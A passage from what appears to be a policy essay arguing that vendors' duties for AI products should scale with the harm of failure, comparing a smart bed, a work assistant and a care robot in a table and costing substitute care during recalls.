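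The vendors' own insurance has limits too. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the company warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Even if the law required a vendor to compensate everyone in full, the vendor might not be able to pay.

### Matching the duty to the harm

The duties should depend on what people lose when the product stops and how easily they can replace it. The amount of AI in the product is a poor guide. A smart bed, an AI assistant for office work and a care robot would need quite different rules:

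| Duty | Smart bed | Work assistant | Care robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline functions | Temperature and base | None | Set the person down safely; call for help |
| Updates | Small first group | Small first group; old model kept ready | Maker's own robots first, then a slow release |
| Notice and support | Date on the box | Six months' notice for business customers | Several years' support and six months' notice |
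| After the maker closes | Local control is enough | Export of files and instructions | Funded servers for a fixed period |
| Loss of use | Refund for lost features | Small fixed payment for long outages | Cost of substitute care |
| Incident reports | Short public summary | Public cause and main suppliers | Full report to a safety regulator |
| User's own plan | None | Second account | A named person who can step in |

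Most of the obligations needed for the bed would be cheap to meet. A bad night is unpleasant but seldom causes a large financial loss, so a court case over lost wages would be out of proportion. Users of the work assistant can keep much of the responsibility, because another service can often do the same job. But they can't keep an old model running or find out which suppliers two services share, so the vendor's main duties should be to give notice before it retires a model and to disclose its suppliers.

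How much a product matters depends on who uses it. A raised bed that won't come down is a nuisance to most people but could trap someone who can't climb out, and a blind person may rely on a chatbot to read the post. The vendor often can't know who depends on its product, so it would be unreasonable to hold it responsible for every use that customers find, but it is responsible for how it sells the product. A company that advertises a robot as a carer should meet the standards for a carer, even if some buyers use it only for laundry. People with special needs could also register with the vendor, which would then give them priority for warnings and repairs.

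The care robot justifies the most expensive duties, because its failure can leave someone without food or unable to get out of a chair. If the maker set aside 5% of a $20,000 price, the $1,000 would buy 33 hours of help at $30 an hour, or about 16 days at two hours a day. That would cover most of the paid care in the three-week recall described earlier.

Money would help much less if every robot stopped on the same day. With 10,000 robots out of service, families would need 20,000 hours of care a day. If each carer can give six hours, covering that would take more than 3,300 carers, and few places have that many free at short notice. Before it sells many care robots, a maker should therefore have to show that a single fault or bad update can't stop them all, and that it can recall them in groups small enough for local carers to cover.
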